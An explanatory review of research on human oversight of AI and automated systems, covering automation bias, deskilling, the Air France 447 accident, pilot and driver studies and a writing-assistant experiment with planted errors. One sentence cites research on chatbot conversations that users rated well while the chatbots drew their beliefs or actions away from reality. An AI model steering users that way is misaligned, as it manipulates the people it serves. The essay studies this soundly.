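# Human understanding and agency in the use of AI systems: effects on control, deskilling and oversight

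## What a user can know about an AI system, and what control requires

Human oversight of AI systems means that a person watches what a system does and steps in when it goes wrong. Hospitals, employers and software companies already rely on it, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Engineers and psychologists have studied the same kind of oversight for decades in cockpits, power stations and factories, where an operator supervises an automatic process that mostly runs itself. That research and newer work on AI repeatedly address two questions: how much a person must understand about a system to control it, and whether using the system erodes the skill needed to control it.

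Suppose a hospital press officer asks a writing assistant for a one-page summary of a drug trial. The draft is fluent, but it attributes a 40 per cent fall in deaths to the drug. In the trial, hospital admissions fell by 40 per cent and deaths did not change. The officer softens the tone, cuts a sentence and sends the page to the newspapers. What would the officer have needed to know to catch the mistake?

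### Kinds of knowledge

Skill with the assistant would not have been enough. The officer knew how to paste in the trial report, ask for a shorter version and undo a change. This is functional understanding, which means knowing how to use a system. Structural understanding means knowing how the system produces its output. A language model builds text from likely continuations of the text before it, so a false sentence can read as smoothly as a true one. Knowing this gives a user reason to distrust the whole page a little, but no reason to single out the second paragraph.

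Knowledge of failures means knowing on which inputs or tasks a system tends to be wrong. With it, the user would have known where to check the draft. A colleague who has used the assistant for a year might have noticed that it mixes up outcomes whenever a trial measured several of them, without knowing why. Task skill is the ability to do or judge the work without the system. A retired statistician who has never used a chatbot would find the error in a minute by comparing the draft with the results table, while an engineer who builds language models might not know how to read the table.

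The terms functional and structural come from research on mental models, which are people's working ideas of what a system does, how it works and when it fails. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) takes the terms from work by Kulesza and colleagues on music recommenders, and treats a structural model as a functional one plus knowledge of how the system works. Much of the case for explaining AI to its users assumes that people who know how a system works can foresee where it will fail. This is easier with simple devices. The paper cites evidence that drivers who understand the logic of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, override it better than drivers who know only its buttons. Knowing how a language model works is a much weaker basis for guessing whether a particular sentence is wrong, so knowledge of failures is best treated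 separately from structural understanding.

### Control, agency and oversight

Control is the ability to steer, correct, override or stop a system so that it does what the user intends. It therefore depends on the result as well as on the ability to intervene. The press officer could do all of these things and did some of them, yet the page that went out was not the one the officer meant to send.

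Agency is broader than control. It means forming one's own aims and judgments and acting on them. A user can have tight control over an assistant but rather little agency, for example if they accept the focus of its first draft of a summary and then carefully direct every revision.

Human oversight is a person's monitoring of a system, with the power and the ability to intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) adds that oversight must be deliberate, meaning that an organisation assigns someone the job and trains them for it. The paper judges oversight effective if it makes harms less likely and less severe. It also describes three levels of ambition. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection requires the person to spot individual bad outputs and decide whether to override them. Synergy, the most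 demanding level, requires the person to do this and leave good outputs alone, well enough that the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

An overseer needs access to the relevant facts, the ability to judge them, attention, time, and the power to act. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) reach nearly the same list through philosophical analysis in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold: causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge to see the risk and know what would avert it), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Because all four are necessary, more of one cannot make up for the lack of another.

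Users can't exercise judgment without access to the relevant information. Statistical training won't help a press officer who hasn't been given the trial report. Gaube and colleagues further distinguish whether the warning signs are available, whether the person notices them, and whether the person interprets them correctly. A failure at any of these points leads to the same missed error, which makes it harder to work out afterwards what to fix.

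Even willing and competent people fail when they lack attention or time. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person can't help drifting off. They class this as a loss of self-control, along with severe sleep deprivation and seizures. A shortage of time can also undermine the other conditions. For example, nobody will manage to press an override that is available for only a split second.

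To have the power to act, an overseer needs permission, a mechanism that works, and an organisation that will accept the consequences of intervening. The overseer must also want to use that power. A human resources manager who has to hire the strongest candidates and also guard against unfair rankings may find that these duties conflict. Someone who has to file a report after every override may let a doubtful output through because they don't expect to have a good explanation for objecting to it.

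Sterz and colleagues point out that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also the usual conditions of moral responsibility. If they are right, an organisation that appoints an overseer who lacks these gains someone to blame without reducing the risk. Gaube and colleagues warn of the same outcome, which they call an illusion of human control. Both papers are conceptual, and neither measures whether meeting the conditions reduces harm. Phrases like "sufficient knowledge" also don't specify which knowledge an overseer needs or how much.

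### Automation bias and automation complacency

Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, whatever the reason. Two of the reasons are automation complacency and automation bias, terms that people often use interchangeably. Automation complacency is checking a system less when it has usually been right. Automation bias is following a system's advice, or treating the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, despite other available evidence to the contrary.

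The press officer could have gone wrong in either way. After fifty good drafts the officer may have stopped opening the trial reports, and that is complacency. Or the officer may have had the report open, seen the word "admissions", and decided that the assistant must have taken the figure for deaths from some other table. That is automation bias. (An officer who checked conscientiously and could not tell the two outcomes apart shows neither. What is missing there is task skill.)

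In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on automation complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly studied separately, and proposed a single model of the two based on attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. On this account, complacency looks more like a way of dividing limited attention than like laziness. It can even be a sensible use of time. If an assistant makes one serious error in 200 drafts and a proper check takes 20 minutes, someone who checks every draft will spend about 67 hours for each error found. Sterz and colleagues accept that diverting attention from a reliable system is rational, but add that a long run without bad consequences teaches people that checking is unnecessary, which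 Parasuraman and Manzey call learned carelessness.

Experimenters can partly separate complacency from automation bias by choosing how the system fails. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues let people get used to an aid that worked and then had it fail, either by giving wrong advice, which they take to trigger automation bias, or by giving none, which they take to reveal complacency. The division is useful but imperfect, because a person who does nothing when no alarm sounds may never have looked at the instruments, or may have looked, seen something odd and trusted the lack of an alarm. Only a record of what the person looked at can distinguish these cases.

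Complacency needs different remedies from discounting contrary evidence. An employer can address complacency by cutting the number of competing tasks or by picking out a subset of outputs for proper review. Neither helps someone who has seen the contrary evidence and discounted it. For that problem, Sterz and colleagues mention having the person form a judgment before seeing the system's. This seems to reduce the influence of the system's answer, though users like such systems less.

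### Lost skill, skill never gained, and Bainbridge's argument

Deskilling is the loss of a task skill through lack of practice. Impaired skill formation is the failure to acquire a skill because the system did the work during learning. A press officer who read trial reports for ten years and then left them to an AI assistant for three may be deskilled. One who has had the assistant since the first day has not lost any skill, but may still miss a false figure in a report.

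The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considered both cases in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about process plants and includes examples from the flight deck. Most work on the subject still starts from her argument. For instance, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies it to AI programs that carry out many steps on their own. Her argument runs roughly as follows.

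1. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator with whatever they could not think how to automate. Mostly this means watching the process, and taking over when something goes wrong.
2. The operator now practises less, and skill declines. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a beginner sends it swinging around the target. After a long spell of only watching, the veteran may handle the plant like a beginner. Diagnosis suffers as well, because people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often.
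3. Watching does not keep the operator informed. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention, for more than about half an hour, on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.
4. The takeover comes at a bad moment. Something is already wrong and the remedy is likely to be unusual, so the operator needs more skill than average and a lighter load.
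5. The most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

An operator who has to take over from an automated system lacks some of the skill needed, and also lacks what later researchers call situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening now, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Bainbridge noticed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator called in by an alarm has no time to do this.

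Several of these steps are empirical claims that studies of people using AI can test. Such studies can examine whether skill declines when a system takes over the practice, how fast it declines, and whether this applies to judgment as well as manual skill. They can also examine whether people check less as the system proves reliable, and whether the cases left to them are harder than the ones the system took over. Bainbridge's paper is a five-page argument with citations and no new experiment. It doesn't estimate how fast skill declines, and it reports only "some concern" about later generations of operators, who would never have run a plant by hand. Its conclusion about training is an inference from the rest of the argument, and would be much weaker if skill turns out to survive long disuse.

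Some of the argument may also not carry over. A person working with a writing assistant sees new output every few seconds, unlike an operator watching a still panel, and reading drafts critically may itself be a form of practice. Bainbridge similarly notes that operators who face frequent alarms get plenty of experience in their normal work. She also argues that people cannot check a computer in real time if it was installed because it decides faster, and on more factors, than they do. That seems right for a fast control loop but wrong for the press officer, who needed one minute and a results table. This part of the problem is smaller when checking the work takes much less effort than doing it.

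Her remedies are testable too. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that isn't possible. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but a wrong number in a fluent AI draft is very hard to notice.

### Measuring what happens to the user

The most direct measure is the number of errors a person catches. Researchers usually plant the errors so they know how many there are. Rismani and colleagues altered a writing assistant so that two of every five suggestions contained a spelling or grammar mistake, and logged which suggestions people accepted. They chose mistakes that are fairly clear, easy to fix and hard to dispute. Such frequent errors make the test somewhat less realistic, because they give users far more reason to stay alert than a false figure that appears once in 200 drafts.

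A count of caught errors also means little without a count of good outputs that the person rejected. Somebody who rejects everything catches every error. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, and the theory behind that phrase has a standard way of handling the problem. Let *H* be the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer rejects and *F* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer also rejects. The reviewer's ability to tell them apart is then

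d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*),

where z turns a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve. Take 100 outputs, of which 10 are wrong. One reviewer rejects 9 of the wrong ones and 45 of the 90 correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.3. Another rejects 6 of the wrong ones and only 3 of the correct ones, for a d′ of about 2.1. The second reviewer misses more errors and is nevertheless the better judge. Which of them a hospital should prefer depends on what a missed error costs there compared with a false alarm.

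To find out whether people have lost a skill, researchers test them without the system. For deskilling, they need to know how the same people performed before they had the system, or how similar people who never had it perform. For impaired skill formation, they need to compare learners who worked with the system and learners who worked without it, using a test that both groups take unaided. Performance can drop after the system is removed even if no skill has been lost, because people arrange their work around a tool, and some of the drop may disappear once they have rearranged it.

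Behaviour logs are another kind of evidence. Rismani and colleagues record how often people request, accept and edit suggestions, and treat this as a measure of "objective control", Draxler and colleagues' term for how much influence a user has over the generated text. These figures measure what users do better than they measure whether users succeed. All of the press officer's edits would have counted towards objective control, even though the false claim would still have gone to the newspapers.

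Self-report is the easiest measure to collect, typically as a set of statements that people rate from one to five. It is a natural way to learn whether a writer feels that a letter is their own, or whether a tool is tiring to use, but it is poor evidence of control. People feel in control when they press a key and the text changes as they expected, and an error they do not notice does not weaken that feeling. The officer who sent out the wrong figure would give the same ratings as a colleague whose draft happened to be correct. People can even give good ratings to harmful interactions. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on chatbot conversations that users rated well although the conversations drew their beliefs or actions away from reality. The plainest case is a stop button that does not work, which Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. An operator who never has occasion to press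 it could report full control for years.

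## Pilots and drivers who must take over from automation

Much of the worry about people who oversee AI comes from aviation, even though airline pilots can switch off the autopilot whenever they like, and they hold licences and take regular tests to show that they can fly without it. The evidence concerns people who really had to take over, often within seconds, although it is old by the standards of AI. The best-known accident happened in 2009, and the main experiments on pilots and drivers date from 2014 and 2020. The automation involved did not generate text or make judgments.

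### Air France 447

An Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 and crashed into the Atlantic a few hours later, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, reconstructs the flight from the recorders.

The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. About ten minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot and the automatic thrust control disconnected. The flight computers also switched to a mode called alternate law, which no longer stopped the pilots from stalling the aeroplane. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and recovery requires lowering the nose. The crew needed to keep the aeroplane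 steady, recognise that the airspeeds were unreliable, and turn to the procedure for that fault.

Instead, the copilot at the controls raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aeroplane climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. The other copilot said "we've lost the speeds", read out warning messages in no clear order, and asked several times for a descent. The copilot at the controls lowered the nose, but not enough. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a continuous stall warning began and lasted 54 seconds. Neither copilot mentioned it, and the one at the controls applied full thrust and kept raising the nose. When the captain returned, the aeroplane was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and he did not identify the stall either. The aeroplane hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, although the left-hand speed display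 had been wrong for only 29 seconds.

Some of this was a failure of understanding. Neither copilot connected the missing speed readings with the procedure. The one at the controls may have taken the rush of air and the shaking as signs that they were flying too fast, although on this aeroplane such shaking occurs only near a stall. He may also have missed what alternate law implied, shared the common belief that the aeroplane could not stall, and dismissed the warning as false. These are the BEA's inferences, since he never explained what he was trying to do. Air France's manual had 38 pages on the physics of high-altitude flight, including why a steep climb there reduces speed so quickly. This structural understanding was available on paper, but it did not guide the crew's actions in the first minute.

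The copilots had also never been trained to fly by hand at high altitude, where the margin before a stall is small. They had practised stalls at about 10,000 feet, knowing that the stall was coming. All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the 2008–09 training season, but it included none of the warning messages that filled the screen on the night of the accident.

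The display made the diagnosis harder. The computers had detected the conflict between the speeds, but the crew saw only messages about its consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. The flight director, a pair of crossbars that show a pilot how to steer, disappeared and reappeared, at times indicating that the nose should go up. The stall warning stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. When the pilot lowered the nose, the speed reading recovered and the warning started again, so the correct action seemed to trigger the alarm. At least twice, he responded by raising the nose.

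The investigation found no earlier training of the copilots in high-altitude hand flying. Although the accident is often cited as a case of deskilling, this finding better supports the view that they never acquired the skill. An internal Air France review found that some long-haul pilots had poor handling abilities, which fits either explanation. In earlier incidents that the BEA studied, almost every crew that heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant, and no crew applied the emergency manoeuvre for lost airspeed in cruise, yet their aeroplanes stayed close to their flight paths. Misunderstanding the fault was therefore common and survivable, and the handling of the controls made it fatal in this accident.

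### Which flying skills last

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, studied how flying skills fade by testing 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full simulator at NASA. The pilots had an average of almost 18,000 flying hours. The researchers expected some kinds of skill to fade more than others because of a 1971 experiment, in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and then kept them from flying for four months. Those pilots' control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills declined sharply.

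The 747 pilots flew with the autopilot, then by hand with the flight director, then by hand with neither. A second pilot carried out their orders but offered no advice. Only 2 of the 16 said they practised with all the aids off at least sometimes. Their hand flying was mostly sound. On the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from 7 of 48 assigned speeds without aids, against 4 of 48 on autopilot, and there was no statistically reliable difference between the conditions. When they broke off a landing and climbed away, however, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds with the flight director and automatic thrust, but only 2 with neither. Partial automation seems to have been harder to manage than none, at least in that busy phase.

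Navigation was much worse. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft along it, and had the pilots use older radio beacons. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune a beacon and fly to it, so they still knew how to use the equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, 6 then failed to fly the published heading, and 3 descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. Only one pilot completed the sequence without an error.

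Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the alerts that normally signal such faults. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing.

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Left the assigned altitude or heading, or neared a stall | Found the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Heading indicator skewed | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
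| All airspeeds wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The pilots' difficulty came after they had noticed a fault. When an altimeter failed, all five pilots who did not check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude. In the airspeed failure, which resembled the one on Air France 447, even pilots who diagnosed the problem correctly often did so too late to avoid a stall warning. Most pilots lowered the nose at the first warning, unlike the Air France copilot, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots triggered the warning at least four times, and one triggered it 13 times.

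Throughout the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76). The researchers suggest that following what the automation does helps pilots keep their mental skills. That is plausible, but the causation could run the other way, or conscientious pilots might be better at both. A sample of sixteen pilots is too small to tell which explanation is right.

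A more basic problem with the study is that nobody had tested these pilots before they spent years with automation, and it had no comparison group without automation. The evidence that they once had the skills is mostly their own report of thorough early training. All 16 remembered plenty of practice with radio beacons and none still practised with them, so for navigation, skill decay is the most likely explanation. The case for decay is weaker for diagnosing strange instrument readings, because 3 of the 16 did not recall much training in it.

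### Drivers who knew the limits

A driver who uses adaptive cruise control still steers, and has to intervene when the system's radar misses something ahead. Gaspar, Carney and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies*, asked whether drivers who understand the system are better at intervening. They gave 231 people a four-question quiz about adaptive cruise control, recruited from the high and low scorers, and ended up with 39 in each group.

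Training then widened the gap. The low scorers learned how to switch the system on, set a speed and switch it off. The high scorers also saw diagrams of how it behaves and where it fails. They learned, for instance, that the radar picks up only what is directly in front of the car, which explains several of the failures. On a later test of the system's limitations, the high scorers got 92 per cent and the low scorers 47 per cent. But 37 of the high scorers and 36 of the low scorers said they now knew more than before, so the drivers' own impressions did not reveal the difference.

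Everyone then drove for about 40 minutes in a simulator. The system failed to respond when the car ahead moved aside to reveal a slow motorcycle, when it moved aside to reveal roadworks, and when it drifted towards the edge of the lane. Among drivers who switched the system off, the well-informed did so sooner, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). They also kept a greater distance from the hazard (p = 0.04). Five ill-informed drivers hit the motorcycle. In the well-informed group, two hit the motorcycle and one hit the drifting car. These counts are far too small to prove anything by themselves, but they fit the other results.

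The benefit depended on the hazard. Almost everyone switched the system off at the roadworks, whatever they knew about it. The groups differed more in their response to the motorcycle, perhaps because a driver could reasonably expect the radar to detect it. In a fourth situation, the system did detect a slow vehicle and began to brake. More of the well-informed drivers switched it off anyway, but among all drivers who did, speed did not differ significantly between the groups.

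Gaspar and colleagues did not assign drivers to the groups at random. Eighteen of the well-informed drivers had used adaptive cruise control before, compared with three of the others, so some of the advantage may come from experience with the system. The training also covered both how the radar works and when it fails, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of understanding how the radar works from the effect of knowing its failures. In an earlier study that they cite (Dickie and Boyle, 2009), drivers who were unaware or unsure of the system's limits used it more often in risky places such as winding roads, which supports the value of knowing those limits.

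### Practice as a remedy

The aviation industry tries to keep pilots' skills from fading by making them practise. This resembles Bainbridge's suggestion of a short period of manual control in every shift. Many airlines let pilots turn off the automatic systems occasionally, and pilots who want to fly on instruments must have done so within the past six months. After the accident, the BEA recommended that the European regulator require regular exercises in hand flying near a stall and in recovering from one, including at high altitude. It also recommended including surprises in simulator training, since pilots who know what is coming don't learn how they react when startled. Air France had already added a session in the summer of 2009 that covered high-altitude flight in alternate law, an approach to a stall and a landing without airspeed indications.

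These measures address what the copilots lacked, but there is little evidence that they work. The BEA lists changes without measuring their effect. Among the Boeing 747 pilots, the 7 who said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in recurrent training handled the simulated failures no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may rehearse a few familiar faults and leave pilots unprepared for others. However, they cite good evidence that computer-based simulators can maintain mental flying skills, and they recommend more frequent practice in navigation and diagnosis. They also propose that pilots monitor the automation more actively, but doubt whether people can keep this up for a system that seldom fails.

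The case for practice is strongest when it exercises the skill people will need if the automation fails. A pilot who spends an hour following flight director commands by hand practises controlling the aircraft, but the automation still works out most of what to do. The equivalent of useful practice for someone who uses an AI assistant would be to do the analysis unaided from time to time, since polishing the assistant's draft would probably not be enough.

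### How far the comparison with AI goes

The split between hand-eye and mental skills is a concern for AI users because people now mostly give AI systems mental work. If the pattern carries over, AI users should expect their skills to decline as the pilots' navigation skills did. Nobody has shown that it does, and the two cases differ. The 747 pilots had stopped navigating by radio beacon altogether, while a writer with an AI assistant still reads and judges text every day.

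The most transferable finding may be that organisations relied on a safety procedure that crews repeatedly failed to use. Air France, Airbus and the regulators all knew that Pitot probes could ice up. They replaced some of the probes and treated the remaining risk as under control because a procedure for lost airspeed existed. The BEA criticised the underlying assumption that a startled crew would first steady the aeroplane and then diagnose the fault. An employer that lists "human review" as the safeguard against bad AI output makes a similar assumption unless it checks what reviewers catch.

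Pilots are a poor match for AI users in how their skills are checked. They are licensed for a particular type of aircraft, and employers retest them throughout their careers. Most people who use a chatbot at work have passed no test of whether they can do the task alone, and will never take one. The pilots' errors are more troubling because they happened despite these protections. But recurrent testing is also less of a safeguard than it looks, since official inspections of Air France had not revealed the two copilots' weakness in manual handling.

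Failures can also be harder to notice with a writing assistant than with an autopilot. When the Air France autopilot disconnected, a loud alarm and a light told the crew at once that something had happened, though they did not know what. Rismani and colleagues point out that writing assistants' errors can be subtle and that the harm is often neither severe nor immediate. They add that developers often try to remove friction from writing, which gives users fewer occasions to stop and look. However, a writer who becomes suspicious can take an hour to look up the source, whereas the Air France crew had less than a minute before the stall warning.

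Ordinary drivers are probably the closer comparison. They receive little instruction in the systems they buy, and nobody retests them. But adaptive cruise control has a few stable limits that fit into an owner's manual, and this helped the drivers in the simulator. A general-purpose assistant handles far more kinds of task, and its weaknesses can change when the developer updates the model, so a list of its failures would be longer and go out of date sooner.

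## Writers who were told how their assistant works

The well-informed drivers had learned in the same lesson how the radar works and where it fails. Two software experiments come closer to testing knowledge of the mechanism alone. In the earlier one, people learned how a music recommender chooses songs, and some results suggest this helped them correct it. In the later one, people learned how a writing assistant produces its suggestions, and their letters contained more mistakes than those of people who had learned only how to use it.

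### Correcting a music recommender

For *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues built an internet radio service called AuPair and had 62 people use it for five days. Only one of them reported any familiarity with computer science. A listener started a station by naming an artist. To correct it, the listener could rate a song, complain that the song was too mellow, or tell the station to prefer or avoid music of a certain description. Everyone had a 15-minute tutorial on these controls. The researchers gave about half of the listeners, picked at random, another 15 minutes on how AuPair chose its songs.

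The extra lesson explained, for example, that AuPair finds similar artists by comparing the words used to describe them, and that distinctive words count for more. A listener who knows this can work out that "Merseybeat" will steer a station better than "oldies".

Six questions measured how well people understood the system. Each gave a goal, such as getting more music like the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would best achieve it. Listeners who had the extra lesson scored clearly higher, both right after the lesson and five days later. Using AuPair did not improve either group's scores. But listeners who had not taken the lesson grew more confident that they understood the system, and by the fifth day they were about as confident as those who had taken it.

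It is less clear that the lesson gave anyone better control. The two groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with their playlists (p = 0.13), and a listener's final score did not predict satisfaction. The benefits Kulesza and colleagues report went to people whose scores rose during the five days. Those people were more likely to think correcting the station had been worth the effort, though the change in score accounted for only 7 per cent of the variation. They were also somewhat more satisfied, but this link was not quite significant (p = 0.053).

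Among listeners who had taken the lesson, those who improved most also used the controls more (a correlation of 0.39). The researchers infer that better understanding led to better corrections, but people may instead have learned from the corrections they made. The researchers doubt this because the other listeners showed no such correlation, but someone who already knows the basics may learn more from each attempt.

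This kind of lesson is also more likely to help people use a music recommender than a writing assistant, because the listener is the only judge of whether a song is right and can tell within seconds. The experiment therefore measured how well people steer a system when they already know it has gone wrong, whereas a writer may never notice that a draft is wrong.

### The cover-letter experiment

Rismani and colleagues recruited 48 people who had written cover letters before and used English every day, but knew little about AI writing assistants. Each had 15 minutes, or 20 on request, to write a cover letter of about 300 words for a customer service job at an invented company. They wrote in a modified version of CoAuthor, an open-source editor. When they pressed Tab, the editor showed up to five suggestions for continuing the text, generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct language model.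 They could insert one, ignore them all, or type a request such as "use positive language" into an Instruction Box to influence the next set.

To plant the mistakes, the software picked two of the five suggestions at random and sent them back to the model. It asked the model to add one mistake, such as a verb that did not agree with its subject, to the first eight words of each.

Before writing, half of the participants watched a video of about four minutes on what the assistant does and how to use it. The other half watched a video of about nine minutes that also explained how it works. It covered how a language model generates a set of suggestions, how the software filters them, and how the text in the editor and in the Instruction Box changes the suggestions that are returned. The short video was meant to give participants what this research calls a functional mental model, and the long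 one a structural model. The listed contents of the two videos did not include the step that inserted the mistakes.

The participants then answered seven questions, three of them about the mechanism. This was a manipulation check, a test of whether the treatment changed what it was supposed to change. In the long-video group, 79 per cent knew that the software filters the suggestions, compared with 21 per cent of the short-video group. Similarly, 67 per cent of the long-video group knew that the Instruction Box and the editor use the same language model, compared with 25 per cent of the short-video group. When asked whether the assistant offers likely continuations of the last sentence, 92 per cent of the long-video group and 75 per cent of the short-video group answered correctly, but this difference was not significant.

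The long video taught people mostly about the assistant's internal workings, such as its filter. Knowing that a filter exists doesn't help anyone see which suggestion has a mistake in it. Most of the short-video group already knew or guessed the most useful of the three facts, that the text is only a likely continuation.

### What the writers did

Rismani and colleagues used the editor's logs to measure control in five ways. They expected the long-video group to score higher on the first four measures in the table and the same on the fifth.

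| Measure | Short video | Long video | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for suggestions, per word of the letter | 0.071 | 0.074 | 0.41 |
| Suggestions accepted, as a share of requests | 65% | 69% | 0.25 |
| Characters deleted in the 20 edits after each acceptance, as a share of accepted text | 17% | 18% | 0.87 |
| Instructions typed, per word of the letter | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.73 |
| Share of the final letter that the writer typed | 61% | 58% | 0.31 |

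None of the differences was significant. The long-video group wrote slightly more detailed instructions, but a handful of cases accounted for this. In the interviews, people in both groups said they took a suggestion when they were stuck or because it sounded like something they would write, reasons that have little to do with how the system works.

The deletion count also understates proofreading. Someone who corrects "have" to "has" deletes two characters, while someone who rewrites a good sentence to suit their taste may delete 40. The prediction about acceptance is odd too, because Rismani and colleagues counted a higher rate as a sign of deliberate control, but somebody who had stopped checking would also accept more.

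The long-video group did make more mistakes than the short-video group. Grammarly, a commercial grammar checker, suggested more corrections per word in their finished letters, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.67). They had also accepted more of the assistant's faulty suggestions per word written, about three in a 300-word letter compared with two in the short-video group (p = 0.015). Faulty suggestions made up 23 per cent of all those they accepted, compared with 15 per cent in the short-video group, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.08).

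Both groups nevertheless screened the suggestions. Two in every five suggestions contained a mistake, so about 40 per cent of those a writer accepted at random would have been faulty. Accepting a faulty suggestion wasn't always a failure, because some people fixed it after inserting it.

Two of the researchers also rated the letters for relevance, flow and tone, and found no significant difference between the groups. The ratings left out grammar, so they don't show whether a reader such as a recruiter would have minded the mistakes.

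People in both groups felt that they were in control and that the letter was theirs. They said this was because the editor let them ask for suggestions when they wanted, reject them, and change anything afterwards. One participant credited themselves with 80 to 85 per cent of the letter because it described their experiences, but added that CoAuthor had helped to formulate most of the words. A few said they lost some control when they ran out of ideas or time and kept asking for suggestions.

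Rismani and colleagues conclude that people's sense of control may depend more on what an interface lets them do than on what they know about the system. The interviews support this, but the experiment did not test it because everyone used the same interface. People's sense of control also did not indicate how good the result was, since the group with more mistakes felt just as much in control.

The long-video group did find the assistant easier to use, rating it 4.4 out of 5 on average against 3.9. But the difference (p = 0.02) did not meet the stricter threshold of p = 0.01 that the researchers set because they tested five kinds of rating.

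### Whether the writers trusted the assistant too much

Rismani and colleagues suggest that the longer explanation made the assistant seem more competent, and that people then relied on it more than they should have. They present this as plausible but not established by the experiment.

There is little direct evidence that the long-video group trusted the assistant more. The survey had no question about trust, and people can find a tool easy to use without believing what it produces. The closest question was whether the suggestions were free of errors. The long-video group agreed slightly more, averaging 2.1 out of 5 against 1.7, but the difference was not significant and both averages are low. Everyone had noticed that the suggestions contained mistakes. If the long-video group had trusted the assistant much more, they should also have accepted more of its suggestions or edited them less,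 and the logs show little sign of either.

Writers' trust in themselves might be a better explanation. One person who had seen the long video felt able "to either use the suggestions effectively or dismiss them if they are bad". Someone who feels this capable may read less carefully without trusting the assistant more, but a single remark is weak evidence for this.

The lesson may also have drawn writers' attention away from the planted mistakes. A language model continues text in a likely way, and most of the text it learned from is spelled correctly, so it seldom misspells a word. It is much more likely to write a fluent sentence about a qualification the applicant doesn't have. A writer who took the long video seriously therefore had good reason to check the content and less reason to check the spelling. Rismani and colleagues similarly suggest that these writers attended more to content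 than to surface errors. If so, the experiment measured oversight only where the lesson gave writers less reason to look. It planted no false claims, so it can't show whether the long-video group would have caught more of them. But the mistakes were so frequent that anyone could have seen within a minute or two that the spelling needed checking too.

The long video may also have left some people less attentive when they started writing, because it lasted five minutes more, although everyone had the same time to write. Five of the 24 people who watched it answered that the assistant does not rely on AI, an error that nobody in the other group made. The researchers think these five misread a negative in the question, because the interviews showed they knew that the assistant relies on AI. But if the longer video made people read a survey question carelessly, it could also have made them proofread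 carelessly. A second video of equal length on an unrelated subject would have settled this.

### How firm the result is

The short-video group also had more native English speakers (16 of 24) than the long-video group (10 of 24). Writers typed about 60 per cent of the text themselves, and Grammarly counts their mistakes as well as the assistant's. The long-video group's letters could therefore contain more mistakes even if both groups had checked the suggestions equally well.

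Rismani and colleagues checked whether native language affected the acceptance of faulty suggestions and found no reliable effect. But when their analysis includes language, the difference between the videos is no longer significant either (p = 0.07 for faulty suggestions accepted per word, and 0.13 for their share of all acceptances). They report no such check for the Grammarly score, where native language is most likely to matter, although the participants were confident about their English and wrote it often.

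The statistical tests also leave some room for doubt. For the Grammarly score, the researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect a difference only in the direction they had predicted. They had predicted fewer mistakes in the long-video group but found more, so this was the wrong test. A two-sided test of the same figures gives p of about 0.025, so the difference would still count as significant. The researchers analysed the accepted suggestions only after seeing the unexpected result in the letters. They describe this analysis as exploratory and say they did not correct for the number of tests.

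With 24 people in each group, the size of the effect is very uncertain. A 95 per cent confidence interval around the estimate of 0.67 runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.25, from a trivial difference to a very large one. The small sample also weakens the findings of no difference, because the study could easily have missed a moderate change in how people edited or gave instructions.

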